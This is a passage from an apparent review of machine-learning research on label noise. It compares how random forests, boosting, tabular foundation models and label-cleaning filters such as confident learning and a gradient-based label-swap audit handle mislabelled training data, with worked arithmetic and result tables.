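By AUC, the random forest was the best of the 11 learners at both the 10 and 40 percent levels, and its score fell the least between them. By F-measure, it was the best at 10 percent, but its score fell the most, and at 40 percent it was behind naive Bayes and RIPPER. The F-measure pattern is much like the one in the 2014 study, and it comes from the same forests and data as the AUC pattern.

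Two members of this team, Van Hulse and Khoshgoftaar, judged random forests less favourably in *Knowledge discovery from imbalanced and noisy data* (2009), concluding that simple learners were often more robust. The F-measures above fit that conclusion, since naive Bayes lost only 0.08 while the forest lost 0.33.

Le Baher, Lemaire and Trinquart (2020) disagree outright with Folleco and colleagues in *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers*. They work at Orange, a telecommunications company, and wanted a classifier for fraud detection, where many labels are doubtful. They tested ten learners or variants on 14 two-class data sets with between 194 and 76,000 examples. Forests of 100 trees did very well on the original labels but were among the worst with noise. Weka's and Scikit-learn's forest programs gave the same result.

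Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both separate the classes with a single flat boundary, were more robust to wrong labels than random forests. So was Khiops, a form of naive Bayes that selects and weights its features, which Le Baher and colleagues recommend when labels are unreliable. Khiops is Orange's own software, so that recommendation calls for some caution, but this does not affect the comparison between forests and the two linear methods.

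A noise level of 1 means that the share of flipped labels equals m, the share of examples in the smaller class. Then m(1 − m) of all examples belong to the smaller class and keep its label, while an equal share, (1 − m)m, belong to the larger class and wrongly receive it. Half of the examples labelled as the smaller class therefore do not belong to it, whatever the value of m. In a data set on truck failures, level 1 means flipping only 1.8 percent of the labels, and every learner's results stayed about the same. In a collection of emails labelled as spam or not, it means flipping 39.4 percent of the labels.

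At a level of 1.25, performance collapsed on three nearly balanced data sets, where 55 to 58 percent of the labels had been flipped. Because most labels were wrong, a learner that found the real pattern would have learned it with the classes reversed.

### What could explain the disagreement

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Data sets | Ensemble of trees | Main measures | Highest share of wrong labels | Result for the ensemble under heavy noise |
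|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Martinez | 54 | Forest, probably 10 trees | Accuracy | 40% nominal | Last of 5 |
| Folleco and colleagues | 7, cleaned first | Forest, 100 trees | AUC, F-measure | 6 to 20%, depending on the data set | First of 11 by AUC, third by F-measure |
| Sáez and colleagues | 40 | Bagged C4.5 | Accuracy | 50% | First of 10 |
| Le Baher and colleagues | 14 | Forests, 100 trees | AUC, balanced accuracy | About 47% at level 1 | Among the worst of 10 |

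The choice of measure explains the two opposite rankings in Folleco and colleagues' experiment. In a set of 1,000 modules, 100 of them fault-prone, their procedure flips 80 labels at the 40 percent level. If three quarters of the flips come from the fault-prone class, 60 of the 100 fault-prone modules are labeled sound, and 20 of the 900 sound ones are labeled fault-prone. If the features separate the two groups perfectly and a learner averages the labels within each group, it gives the fault-prone modules a score of 40 percent and the sound ones a score of about 2 percent.

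The ranking is still perfect, so the AUC is 1. But no score exceeds 50 percent, so the learner predicts no faults and its F-measure is zero. A lower threshold, such as 20 percent, would restore every correct prediction. A forest with a low F-measure could therefore still work well for a user who only needs to know which modules to inspect first, or who has enough reliable labels to choose a new threshold.

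AUC also puts single trees and rule learners at a disadvantage, because they give the same score to every case in a leaf or under a rule. Folleco and colleagues ran two versions of C4.5. The version without pruning and with smoothed class shares in the leaves had a higher average AUC than the other (0.945 against 0.864) but a slightly lower F-measure (0.721 against 0.730). Because AUC favours fully grown trees this much, it will also favour random forests, which are made of them.

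But the measure cannot be the whole explanation, because Le Baher and colleagues also used AUC and their forests still declined sharply. The number of trees cannot be either, because their forests had 100 trees, the same number as in Folleco and colleagues' experiment.

Class balance alone does not explain the conflict either. Le Baher and colleagues report that the forests declined both on the spam data, where the smaller class makes up 39 percent of the examples, and on a set of census records, where it makes up 24 percent. Imbalance does matter in combination with which class contains the errors. With the same number of flips at each level, the forest's average F-measure was 0.881 when Folleco and colleagues flipped labels only in the larger class, and 0.544 when they flipped labels only in the smaller, fault-prone class.

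The amount of noise is a better explanation. Folleco and colleagues set the number of flipped labels at twice the noise level times the number of fault-prone modules, so their 40 percent level changed only about 10 percent of the labels across all seven data sets. The forest in the 2014 study also still ranked first at 10 percent noise. The two studies conflict much less than they appear to from their nominal noise levels, because they mostly cover different ranges of actual noise.

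Cleaning the data before the experiment probably mattered too. It removed 26 percent of all the modules and, in the largest data set, half of the fault-prone ones. The remaining modules were very easy to classify, with an average AUC of 0.99 across all 11 learners before any noise was added. Le Baher and colleagues used uncleaned versions of the same NASA data sets, which were not identical to the originals, and on three of them the learners did little better than guessing.

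A filter that removes examples whose labels a model cannot predict will remove genuine exceptions as well as errors. The remaining examples lie in broad regions where most labels agree. The votes of many trees cancel scattered errors well in such regions, as they did in Nikolaou's experiment with one informative feature. A forest also loses less accuracy on such data because there are fewer small patterns to confuse with noise. None of these studies varied only the cleaning, so how much it contributes to the effect is unknown.

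The researchers also meant different things by "robust". Folleco and colleagues ranked learners mainly by their average score over all noisy conditions, so a learner could rank highly because it started with a high score. Smith and Martinez, like Le Baher and colleagues, looked at how far each learner's score fell. For data with a few percent of wrong labels, someone choosing a classifier should care more about the score itself than the drop, and the studies agree that forests score well there. Under heavy noise on uncleaned data, the two studies that looked at the drop both found forests near the bottom, despite using different measures and numbers of trees.

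### Boosting and the cost of caution

Boosting is especially vulnerable to wrong labels because each tree concentrates on the errors of earlier ones. Smith and Martinez point out that boosting gives more and more weight to the examples it keeps getting wrong, which often include the mislabelled ones. Sáez and colleagues review earlier experiments in which boosting was usually more accurate than bagging at low noise and less accurate as noise increased.

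Two remedies are to limit how much weight any single example can receive and to change the loss function. Le Baher and colleagues tried two symmetric losses in XGBoost, a widely used boosting program. As theory predicts, the results were more stable than with two ordinary losses, but they were also much less accurate in most of the experiments. On the spam data and a set of phishing websites, the symmetric losses did better only above a level of 0.66, when more than a quarter of the labels were wrong.

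Part of the reason may be that a loss has to suit the algorithm that uses it, as Le Baher and colleagues note. XGBoost normally uses the curvature of the loss to decide how far each update should go, and these two losses have zero curvature. Gaining robustness this way lowers accuracy on almost every data set that is not very noisy.

### Networks that read the training set as context

Since 2025, the most accurate learners on standard tabular benchmarks have included tabular foundation models. These are neural networks that researchers train once, on millions of artificial tables. The user then gives the network a complete labelled training set together with the new cases, and it returns class probabilities without changing its weights, a process called in-context learning.

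In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) describe a network of this kind with about 28 million weights. They evaluated it on two collections of 51 and 300 data sets, which include regression as well as classification tasks. Without tuning, it beat a tuned and ensembled version of the previous leader, RealTabPFN-2.5, and was well ahead of heavily tuned boosted trees. Qu and colleagues also report that both TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5 are quite robust to added label noise compared with tree-based models. The more accurate learners were therefore also the more robust ones, unlike in the 2014 comparison of perceptrons and forests.

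Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested a related network, TabPFN, on an artificial two-class problem. The training set had 6,000 examples and 16 features, only two of them informative. The AUC did not fall when they flipped up to 35 percent of the labels. The network's attention weights determine how much each part of the table contributes to a calculation. Even with 35 percent of the labels flipped, most of the attention in the last layer went to the two informative features.

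This evidence is weaker than it may seem. At 35 percent noise, the factor 1/(1 − 2e)² is about 11, so 6,000 noisy examples are equivalent to roughly 540 clean ones, which should be plenty for learning a pattern in two features. Hu and Ghelichi tested no other learner on the same problem, so a forest with large leaves might have done equally well. AUC also measures only the ranking, which random flips preserve on average.

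There is still good reason to expect such networks to resist noise. Their weights stay fixed, so they don't go through the long series of updates in which a conventional network memorises wrong labels. But they could copy a wrong label from the table they are given, depending on what they learned from the artificial tables.

In that earlier training, the network sees part of an artificial table with its labels and has to predict the labels of other rows. Its loss is

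average of −log q(y | x, D),

where D is the labelled part of the table, x is a new row, y is its label and q is the probability that the network gives to that label. Copying an unreliable label raises this loss, because the copied label often does not match those of similar rows. The lowest possible loss comes from weighing every explanation of the labels by how plausible it is, given the whole table. The artificial tables of Qu and colleagues also leave out some of the variables that produced them, so the features do not always determine the label, and the network has to learn how far to trust a single example.

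Take the earlier problem of a lone B among examples of class A. Let π be the chance, before seeing the label, that the example is a genuine exception, and let e be the noise rate. With two classes, the probability that the B is genuine is

π(1 − e) / (π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e).

If π is 5 percent, the B label has an 84 percent chance of being correct when 1 percent of the labels are wrong, but only a 17 percent chance when 20 percent are wrong. An ideal learner would follow the B label in the first case and ignore it in the second. It can estimate the noise rate from the rest of the table by checking how often similar rows have different labels. A vote of five or a forest with single-example leaves uses the same rule in both cases, unless the user changes its settings.

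The attention mechanism makes this kind of adjustment possible. For each new case, the network weights the training rows and combines them, somewhat like a nearest-neighbour vote with an adjustable number of voters. It can spread the weight over many rows or concentrate it on one. Qu and colleagues tested whether it could concentrate on one row by placing a single example of one class in a table with up to 15,000 examples from other groups. With its attention mechanism, TabICLv2 still classified all the test cases near that example correctly. If the example had been mislabelled, the same concentration of weight would presumably have led the network to misclassify those cases.

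How closely real networks approach the ideal is uncertain. Hu and Ghelichi hypothesise that TabPFN learned to look for relationships that hold across a whole table, because memorising the quirks of one artificial table did not help with the next. To test this, researchers would have to train comparable networks on different kinds of artificial tables and compare their robustness. Qu and colleagues compared TabICLv2 with tree-based models, many of which are vulnerable to noise, so their results do not show whether it would be less affected by noise than RIPPER or naive Bayes.

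These results, together with the nine-learner vote and bagged C4.5, suggest that accuracy and robustness do not conflict in general. They conflict in learners that pick up small patterns without checking whether the surrounding labels are reliable enough to support them. A learner that makes this check can stay more accurate than the others as noise increases, but it still loses some accuracy. At 40 percent noise, the lone B in the example has a 7 percent chance of being genuine, so even the ideal learner would ignore it and misclassify the few cases where it was real.

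## How external cleaning finds wrong labels

Most external cleaning methods flag an example as suspect when a model trained on other examples does not predict its recorded label. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled, and when it is low, cleaning discards correctly labelled examples. Recall is the share of mislabelled examples that the method flags, and when it is low, errors stay in the data.

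### Filters that take a vote

Nearest-neighbour editing, which Wilson published in 1972, removes every training example whose label differs from the majority label of its three nearest neighbours. A classifier then gives each new example the label of its nearest neighbour among the remaining training examples. A repeated version of the method applies the removal rule again to the examples that remain.

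Suppose there are two classes, with 20 percent of labels flipped at random, and all the true labels in a region agree. Most of an example's three nearest neighbours will then disagree with a correct label 10.4 percent of the time, and agree with a wrong label equally often. One round of editing would therefore lower the share of wrong labels there from 20 to 2.8 percent. But in the earlier pocket of two B examples among As, each B has one B and two As as its nearest neighbours, so editing removes both Bs even if every label is right.

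In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) extended the idea to any set of learning algorithms:

1. Split the training set into several parts (they used four).
2. For each part, train every algorithm on the other parts.
3. Let each resulting classifier predict the labels of the part it did not train on. It votes against an example if its prediction differs from the recorded label.
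4. Remove the examples with enough votes against them, and train the final learner on the rest.

The main filters differ in who votes and how many votes it takes.

| Filter | Algorithms that vote | Votes needed to remove an example |
|---|---|---|
| Same-learner | The algorithm to be trained afterwards | 1 of 1 |
| Majority | Decision tree, 1-nearest-neighbour, linear machine | 2 of 3 |
| Consensus | The same three | 3 of 3 |
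| Diverse | Nine dissimilar algorithms | 5 of 9 |

A linear machine computes one weighted sum of the features per class and predicts the class with the largest sum.

Brodley and Friedl tested the first three filters on data that is hard to label, such as satellite measurements of land cover in 11 classes. They added errors only between classes that an expert considered easy to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland. At their 20 percent noise level, 435 of the 3,063 training labels (14.2 percent) were wrong. The table is based on their counts, and its same-learner filter uses 1-nearest-neighbour.

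| Filter | Examples removed | Precision | Good examples lost | Injected errors kept | Wrong labels in the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-learner | 969 | 34% | 24% | 24% | 5.0% |
| Majority | 895 | 40% | 20% | 18% | 3.6% |
| Consensus | 446 | 57% | 7% | 42% | 6.9% |

The true precision was probably higher, because any natural errors that a filter removed were counted as good examples in these figures. Brodley and Friedl recommend the consensus filter when data are scarce and the majority filter when data are plentiful, because losing good examples then matters less than keeping bad ones.

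A filter can also delete most of a class. On Australian bush-fire records, the task was to grade each day from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe). With no noise added, the majority filter kept 84 percent of the days without a fire but only 49 of the 972 days with one. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the features could not distinguish the grades of fire or that the grades were too subjective. In either case, the filter removed most of the fire days because the three algorithms could not predict their grades.

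### Why the voters should differ

Suppose each of three detectors flags 20 percent of the correct labels and misses 20 percent of the wrong ones. By Brodley and Friedl's formulas, if the detectors make their mistakes independently, a majority filter, which removes an example when at least two detectors flag it, loses 10.4 percent of the correctly labeled examples and keeps 10.4 percent of the mislabeled ones. A consensus filter, which removes an example only when all three flag it, loses 0.8 percent of the correctly labeled examples but keeps 48.8 percent of the mislabeled ones. If all three detectors are wrong about the same examples, neither filter is better than a single detector.

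On the land-cover data, the consensus filter discarded 7 percent of the good examples. It would have discarded about 1.4 percent if its three detectors had made independent mistakes, each at the same rate as 1-nearest-neighbour. The difference may be partly due to natural labelling errors among the examples counted as good, which all three detectors correctly rejected, and otherwise due to mistakes the detectors shared.

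A filter that uses the same learner as the final classifier tends to miss the same errors. If several wrong labels lie close together, a decision tree may give them their own leaf. Trees trained on three quarters of the data will often form much the same leaf, so they predict the wrong label for the held-out examples in the cluster, and the filter keeps those examples. The filter most reliably removes isolated errors, many of which pruning would have stopped the tree from fitting anyway. It can also remove a correctly labeled exception that the trees got wrong when part of the data was held out, so the final tree can't learn that exception from the full set.

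The diverse filter uses the nine dissimilar learners from Smith and Martinez's larger voting ensemble. They were chosen using a measure of diversity that, unlike many, also counts cases where two algorithms are both wrong but predict different classes. Each algorithm votes on every example through ten-fold cross-validation, so the filter trains 90 models.

The filter's nine detectors all learn from the same noisy labels, so they cannot be fully independent. If they were independent and each had a 20 percent error rate, their majority would be wrong only 2 percent of the time. Smith and Martinez judged the filter by the accuracy of classifiers trained on its output and did not report how many injected errors it found.

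The voters can also be trained with the same algorithm on different data. The cross-validated committees filter splits the data into parts, trains one decision tree for each part on all the other parts, and removes the examples that every tree misclassifies. Each example is in the training data of all but one tree, so the trees can all misclassify it only if pruning keeps those that trained on it from fitting its label.

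A recent method replaces votes with average error rates. Liu, Jin and Han (2026), in *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling*, draw many random subsets that each include any given example with probability q. They measure the cross-validation error within each subset, then score every example by the average error of the subsets that contain it. A mislabelled example has a slightly higher score because all of its subsets contain at least one wrong label. Among N examples, it raises the expected share of wrong labels in its subsets by about

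(1 − q) / ((N − 1)q + 1).

For 1,000 examples and q = 0.4, that is only 0.15 percentage points, so the method needs very many subsets. Their illustration used two million, and they calculated the share of wrong labels directly instead of estimating it from classification errors. Their theory also assumes that mislabelled examples have the same distribution of features as correctly labelled ones, so it does not cover errors concentrated on hard cases.

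### Weighting and relabelling

A filter either keeps or removes each example, while weighting keeps every example but reduces the influence of suspect ones. In Smith and Martinez's version, the weight is the share of the nine algorithms that predict the recorded label, so an example has a weight of 7/9 if seven of them predict its label.

The perceptron multiplies an example's error term by the example's weight, and the random forest draws low-weight examples less often for its bootstrap samples. C4.5, RIPPER and 5-nearest-neighbour add up weights where they would normally count examples. If three of the five nearest neighbours have wrong labels and weights of 2/9 each, and the other two have correct labels and weights of 7/9 each, the correct class wins by 1.56 to 0.67.

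Relabelling replaces the suspect label and keeps the example at full weight. Automatic data enhancement, for instance, changes a label when a neural network gives it a low probability. Polishing trains decision trees to predict each feature and the class from the rest of the row. It then adopts the predicted values that raise accuracy on validation data. Relabelling is riskier than removal because changing a correct label adds an error to the data, while removing a good example only loses that example. With more than two classes, the method also has to choose the right replacement.

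### Confident learning

The filters above count predictions and ignore how confident they are. Confident learning uses the predicted probabilities, and it adjusts for the fact that a model may be surer about some classes than others. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, describe the procedure:

1. Obtain class probabilities for every example from a model that did not train on it, using cross-validation.
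2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign each example to the class whose threshold its probability exceeds. If there are several, take the most probable one. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples for each pair of recorded and assigned classes, and rescale the counts so that each recorded class has its actual number of examples. The counts for pairs that disagree estimate the number of errors.
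5. In each recorded class, remove the estimated number of errors, starting with the examples whose recorded label has the lowest probability.

For example, in a set of cat and dog photographs, those labelled cat might have an average cat probability of 90 percent, and those labelled dog an average dog probability of 60 percent. A photograph labelled cat with a dog probability of 65 percent passes the 60 percent dog threshold and counts as a likely error. A photograph labelled dog with a cat probability of 70 percent passes neither threshold and does not count as a likely error, although a simple filter would remove it.

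If 100 photographs are labelled dog, and the method assigns 60 of them to dog and 20 to cat, it rescales these counts to 75 and 25. It then removes the 25 photographs with the lowest dog probabilities. (Another version removes examples separately for each pair of classes, starting with those for which the other class leads by most.)

### Finding errors from a single training run

Cross-validation trains several extra models so that no label is checked by a model trained on it. Pickler and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. They compared detection methods on image and tabular data, flagging exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels and measuring the share of wrong labels missed. With this number flagged, each missed error means one correctly labeled example is flagged instead, so precision and recall are equal.

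The most consistent method needed only one ordinary training run. It averages each example's predicted probabilities over all epochs. The example's score is the logarithm of the highest average among the other classes minus the logarithm of the recorded class's average. A high score means that the network favoured another class for much of its training. The table lists this method as the averaged margin, and confident learning in the table is the version described above.

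| Data | Wrong labels | Missed by the loss at the last epoch | Missed by the averaged margin | Missed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20%, random | 9.0% | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20%, each class to one other | 13.3% | 6.1% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10N | 9%, human | 33.9% | 23.4% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10N | 40%, human | 15.8% | 12.6% | 16.5% |
| Clothing photographs | 38%, natural | 32.3% | 28.4% | 38.4% |
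| Letter recognition (tabular) | 20%, random | 9.1% | 3.7% | 15.8% |
| Human activity (tabular) | 20%, random | 33.9% | 8.3% | 25.6% |
| Heart monitoring (tabular) | 20%, random | 45.4% | 30.6% | 40.7% |

CIFAR-10N consists of the CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from human annotators. On the set where 9 percent of those labels are wrong, even the averaged margin missed almost a quarter of the errors, compared with 7 percent of the random errors in the first row.

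Using the true noise rate as the budget gives every method information that a user would not have. Pickler and colleagues also let confident learning choose how many examples to flag and gave the averaged margin the same number. The averaged margin still missed fewer errors, so the budget does not explain confident learning's poor results. Pickler and colleagues suggest that cross-validation weakens detection because each model trains on less data and models from different folds may not be equally confident.

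A single training run works if it stops before the network has memorised many wrong labels. Pickler and colleagues chose when to stop by accuracy on noisy validation data, but on the human-activity and heart-monitoring data, the networks had still memorised many errors by then. The last epoch's loss therefore missed a third or more of them. Averaging the loss over epochs helped because it included the earlier ones.

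In one class of the clothing data, 1,185 labels were wrong and 149 were right, and most of the methods did no better than random guessing on that class.

### Finding errors after memorisation

Someone who receives a trained network with its training data may have no record of the earlier epochs. If the network has memorised the labels, its loss is of little use for finding the wrong ones. Early in training, the network might give a wrong label a probability of 5 percent, for a loss of 3.0. Once it gives both right and wrong labels a probability of 99 percent, the loss is 0.01 for each.

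Li and colleagues measured this change on CIFAR-10N with 40 percent wrong labels. After two epochs, the loss ranked wrong labels above right ones with an AUC of 0.98. After 40 epochs, when the network had fitted 99 percent of the wrong labels, the AUC had fallen to 0.76. The size of each example's gradient became about as uninformative as the loss, since the two shrink together.

Their label-swap audit uses the pattern of the gradient instead of its size. For an example whose recorded class has probability p, they show that

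gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of φ,

where φ is the score of the recorded class minus a weighted average of the other scores, with the averaging weights held fixed. Memorisation drives 1 − p towards zero, but dividing the gradient by its total size cancels that factor. A gradient of (3, 1) and one of (0.03, 0.01) both become (0.75, 0.25).

The audit takes the trained network and its labelled training examples, and proceeds as follows:

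1. For each example, compute the gradient for selected weights in the network's last four blocks. Take absolute values and divide by their sum. The result, called the allocation, is the share of the update that falls on each weight.
2. Average the allocations of all the examples with the same recorded label.
3. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's allocation, and recompute the allocation as if the example had that label.
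4. For both labels, compute a margin: the allocation's similarity to the average for that label, minus its similarity to the closest average for any other class.
5. Flag the example if the alternative label has the larger margin, and propose that label as the correction.

An allocation depends on both the input and the label. A cat image labelled as a dog combines a cat's visual features with a dog label's error signal, so it matches neither group well. If the label is changed to cat, the image matches the other cats. On the same CIFAR-10N labels, the audit's AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.97 as the network memorised the labels.

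Li and colleagues compared the audit with confident learning on 11 sets of noisy image labels, using 5,000 examples from each. The audit used a fully trained network.

| | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
|---|---|---|
| Further trainings | 4 | None |
| Mean AUC | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| Mean precision | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Examples flagged, relative to the number of wrong labels | 93% | 74% |
| Examples flagged on CIFAR-100 with clean labels | 4.6% | 1.0% |
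| Time on CIFAR | about 23 minutes | 14 seconds |

The difference in AUC was not statistically significant, but the audit was more precise on all 11 sets. Comparing 23 minutes with 14 seconds overstates the audit's speed advantage, because the 23 minutes produce probabilities for all 50,000 training images and the 14 seconds cover only 5,000. The audit's running time grows in proportion to the number of examples, so auditing the full set should take a little over two minutes, about a tenth of the 23 minutes.

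The audit is less necessary for anyone who still has an early copy of the network. After two epochs of training, the plain loss had an AUC of 0.98 or more for detecting wrong labels on every CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10N label set for which Li and colleagues report it.

The audit was much weaker on text. Its mean AUC across nine settings was 0.72, still higher than the 0.53 to 0.58 of other scores that use only the final model. On a set of news articles with 37 percent wrong labels, the audit of one language model flagged about 1 percent of the examples. On a set of question pairs with 39 percent wrong labels, the flagged share ranged from 2 to 47 percent over five training runs. Li and colleagues describe the flagged share as a lower limit on the noise rate once a model has fitted its wrong labels, but the share exceeded the true rate in two of those five runs.

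### What cleaning leaves behind

Precision and recall determine how much noise remains after cleaning. Li and colleagues relate them to the share of examples flagged:

share flagged = noise rate × recall / precision.

The averages in the table above give a recall of about 0.74 × 0.94 = 0.70 for the audit and about 0.93 × 0.85 = 0.79 for confident learning. The first two rows below show these rates applied to 1,000 examples, 200 of which are mislabelled. The other rows use results from two label sets with noise rates close to 20 percent, namely CIFAR-10 with random errors and CIFAR-10N with human errors.

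| Method and errors | Wrong labels removed | Good examples lost | Wrong labels left | Remaining noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning, average | 158 | 28 | 42 | 5.2% |
| Audit, average | 139 | 9 | 61 | 7.2% |
| Confident learning, random errors | 194 | 8 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Audit, random errors | 188 | 3 | 12 | 1.4% |
| Confident learning, human errors | 165 | 10 | 35 | 4.3% |
| Audit, human errors | 137 | 6 | 63 | 7.4% |

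On average, confident learning removes 19 more errors than the audit but also discards 19 more correctly labeled examples. The type of error matters more than the choice between these methods. Both methods remove nearly all the random errors, but the audit leaves almost a third of the errors made by people.

Relabelling the audit's 148 flagged examples would keep all 1,000 examples but could leave more noise than removing them. The audit's proposed label was the true class for a median of 73 percent of wrong labels. At that rate, about 38 of the 139 detected errors would get another wrong label, and the 9 correctly labelled examples flagged by mistake would become errors. Adding the 61 undetected errors gives 108 wrong labels, or 10.8 percent. The figure may be lower, because the audit's proposals are probably right more often for flagged examples than for wrong labels in general.

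The errors that remain are mostly between classes that are easy to confuse. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, the audit found 54 percent of the errors that put an image in an unrelated group of classes, but only 28 percent of those within a group, such as one kind of tree labelled as another. With 1,000 species of plants and animals, it found 97 percent of the labels that Li and colleagues had changed to a random species, but 49 percent of those they had changed to a related one.

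## When cleaning beats built-in tolerance, and when it does not

Cleaning makes a classifier more accurate if removing wrong labels helps more than losing some correct ones hurts. Under the theory of random two-class noise, n examples with a share e of wrong labels are worth about n(1 − 2e)² correctly labelled ones, which gives a rough way to compare the two effects.

Suppose two filters each remove 80 percent of the wrong labels. A careless filter also removes 20 percent of the correct ones, and a careful filter removes only 5 percent. The table shows how many clean examples 100 training examples are worth.

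| Wrong labels | No cleaning | Careless filter | Careful filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| 5% | 81 | 73 | 87 |
| 10% | 64 | 66 | 80 |
| 20% | 36 | 53 | 65 |
| 40% | 4 | 29 | 37 |

The careless filter does more harm than good when fewer than about 9 percent of the labels are wrong, and the careful one when fewer than about 2 percent are. The real break-even points are probably higher, because filters tend to remove hard cases and rare exceptions, which a learner cannot infer from the remaining examples, and because a filter trained on noisier labels makes more mistakes.

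### Cleaning in the 54-data-set study

Smith and Martinez first tested cleaning without adding any noise to the data. They tried eight filters and two weighting methods with each of five learners. Only three of the 50 combinations were significantly more accurate than the same learner without cleaning. At the usual 5 percent threshold, two or three would pass by chance if no method worked.

Three of the filters significantly lowered the accuracy of every learner. The random forest's accuracy fell from 81.2 to 78.2 percent after repeated nearest-neighbour editing, to 75.1 percent after a filter that removes every example 1-nearest-neighbour misclassifies, and to 68.2 percent after automatic noise removal. At 20 percent noise, the last two still lowered the forest's accuracy, from 72.9 percent without cleaning to 70.4 and 65.1 percent. A given filter may therefore not help even when the noise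 rate is high.

The diverse filter, which uses nine dissimilar learners, was much safer. It made no significant difference without injected noise, and it significantly helped all five learners when injected noise was 10 percent or higher.

| Learner, after the diverse filter | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Points gained at 20% | Points gained at 40% | Reduction in error at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
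| Perceptron | 81.80 | 80.66 | 78.17 | 74.82 | 69.44 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 22% |
| Random forest | 81.66 | 79.91 | 78.23 | 75.45 | 70.11 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 26% |
| 5-nearest-neighbour | 79.40 | 78.35 | 76.62 | 74.38 | 69.67 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 18% |
| C4.5 | 79.55 | 78.35 | 76.65 | 73.42 | 69.14 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 16% |
| RIPPER | 78.98 | 77.82 | 76.43 | 73.97 | 69.90 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 14% |

At 40 percent noise, the filter raised the forest's accuracy from 59.8 to 70.1 percent and improved it on 51 of the 54 data sets. The filtered forest was still 11 points less accurate than an unfiltered forest trained without injected noise. The filter recovered about half of the accuracy lost at 40 percent noise and almost two thirds at 20 percent.

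Cleaning also undid the reversal between the learners. With the diverse filter, the perceptron and the forest were the two most accurate learners from zero to 30 percent noise. At 40 percent, all five learners were within one point of each other, compared with a spread of more than five points without cleaning. The learners that had lost most to wrong labels gained most from cleaning, so built-in tolerance and cleaning partly do the same job.

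Smith and Martinez found that from 20 percent noise upwards, every learner with the diverse filter was more accurate than the best single learner without it. At 40 percent, the least accurate filtered learner scored 69.1 percent, and the best unfiltered one, RIPPER, scored 65.1 percent. They also remark that at high noise "the built-in noise handling mechanisms of learning algorithms become more beneficial". They were comparing only learners without cleaning, to explain why C4.5, RIPPER and 5-nearest-neighbour overtook the perceptron and the forest.

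### How much the choice of filter matters

Filtering with the same algorithm that is later trained gave much smaller gains than the diverse filter. At 20 percent noise, it improved the five learners by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 3.6 for the diverse filter. At 40 percent, the averages were 2.5 and 7.3 points. At that noise level, the random forest gained only 3.0 points when a forest filtered its training data, less than a third of its gain from the diverse filter.

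Part of this gap probably arises because a filter and a classifier of the same kind miss some of the same errors. The filtering procedure may also contribute. Smith and Martinez describe cross-validation for the diverse filter but not for the same-learner filter. If a forest filtered the same examples it was trained on, it would have kept many wrong labels because it had already fitted them.

A filter can be useful with fewer than nine learners. With the three-learner consensus filter, the forest reached 77.3 percent at 20 percent noise and 68.9 percent at 40 percent. At both levels, it gained more than four fifths as much as it did with the diverse filter. The cross-validated committees filter, whose learners are all decision trees, gave the forest about half of the diverse filter's gain at 40 percent noise, so a few learners of different kinds worked better than several of the same kind.

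Giving suspect examples less weight worked about as well as removing them. Without injected noise, the forest was 80.8 percent accurate when examples were weighted by the nine learners' votes and 81.2 percent accurate without cleaning. At 40 percent noise, its accuracy was 70.7 percent with weighting and 70.1 percent with filtering. The difference was larger for C4.5, which reached 70.8 percent with weighting and 69.1 percent with filtering. These results slightly favor filtering when little noise is expected and weighting when a lot is expected.

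### Cleaning for one learner, or a vote of nine

A majority vote of the diverse filter's nine learners, trained on the uncleaned data, was more accurate on average than any single learner trained on the filtered data.

| Classifier | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single learner, diverse filter | 81.80 | 80.66 | 78.23 | 75.45 | 70.11 |
| Vote of nine, no cleaning | 83.36 | 82.06 | 79.87 | 77.09 | 72.04 |
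| Vote of nine, each member with a same-learner filter | 82.98 | 81.66 | 79.87 | 77.74 | 73.29 |
| Vote of perceptron, forest and 5-nearest-neighbour, no cleaning | 82.64 | 80.75 | 77.14 | 72.37 | 64.94 |

On average, the vote of nine led the best filtered learner by 1.4 to 1.9 points at every noise level, and its advantage over each of the five filtered learners was statistically significant. But at 40 percent noise, the filtered perceptron was still more accurate than the vote on 18 of the 54 data sets. At the same noise level, the vote led a weighted C4.5 tree by only 1.2 points, which was not a significant difference.

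Filtering and voting use the same information. The filter deletes an example if most of the nine learners reject its label, and a single learner then trains on the remaining data. That learner therefore gets part of the information in the majority's predictions. Voting applies the majority's predictions directly to each new case, including cases that the single learner would misclassify after training on the cleaned data.

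The two methods also differ in when they do their computing. The diverse filter trains 90 models for cross-validation and then the final one, while the vote trains only nine. But the vote has to run all nine models each time it classifies a case, whereas after filtering only the final model has to run. If a classifier has to make millions of quick predictions, that speed may justify the extra training and the loss of one or two points of accuracy.

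When Smith and Martinez filtered each voting member's training data with that member's own algorithm, the vote became significantly less accurate at zero and 10 percent noise, was unchanged at 20 percent, and became significantly more accurate at 30 and 40 percent. They did not report results for a vote whose members all trained on data from the diverse filter. That better filter might have helped at lower noise levels, but it might also have made the members more alike, because all of them would have lost the examples that most of them found hard.

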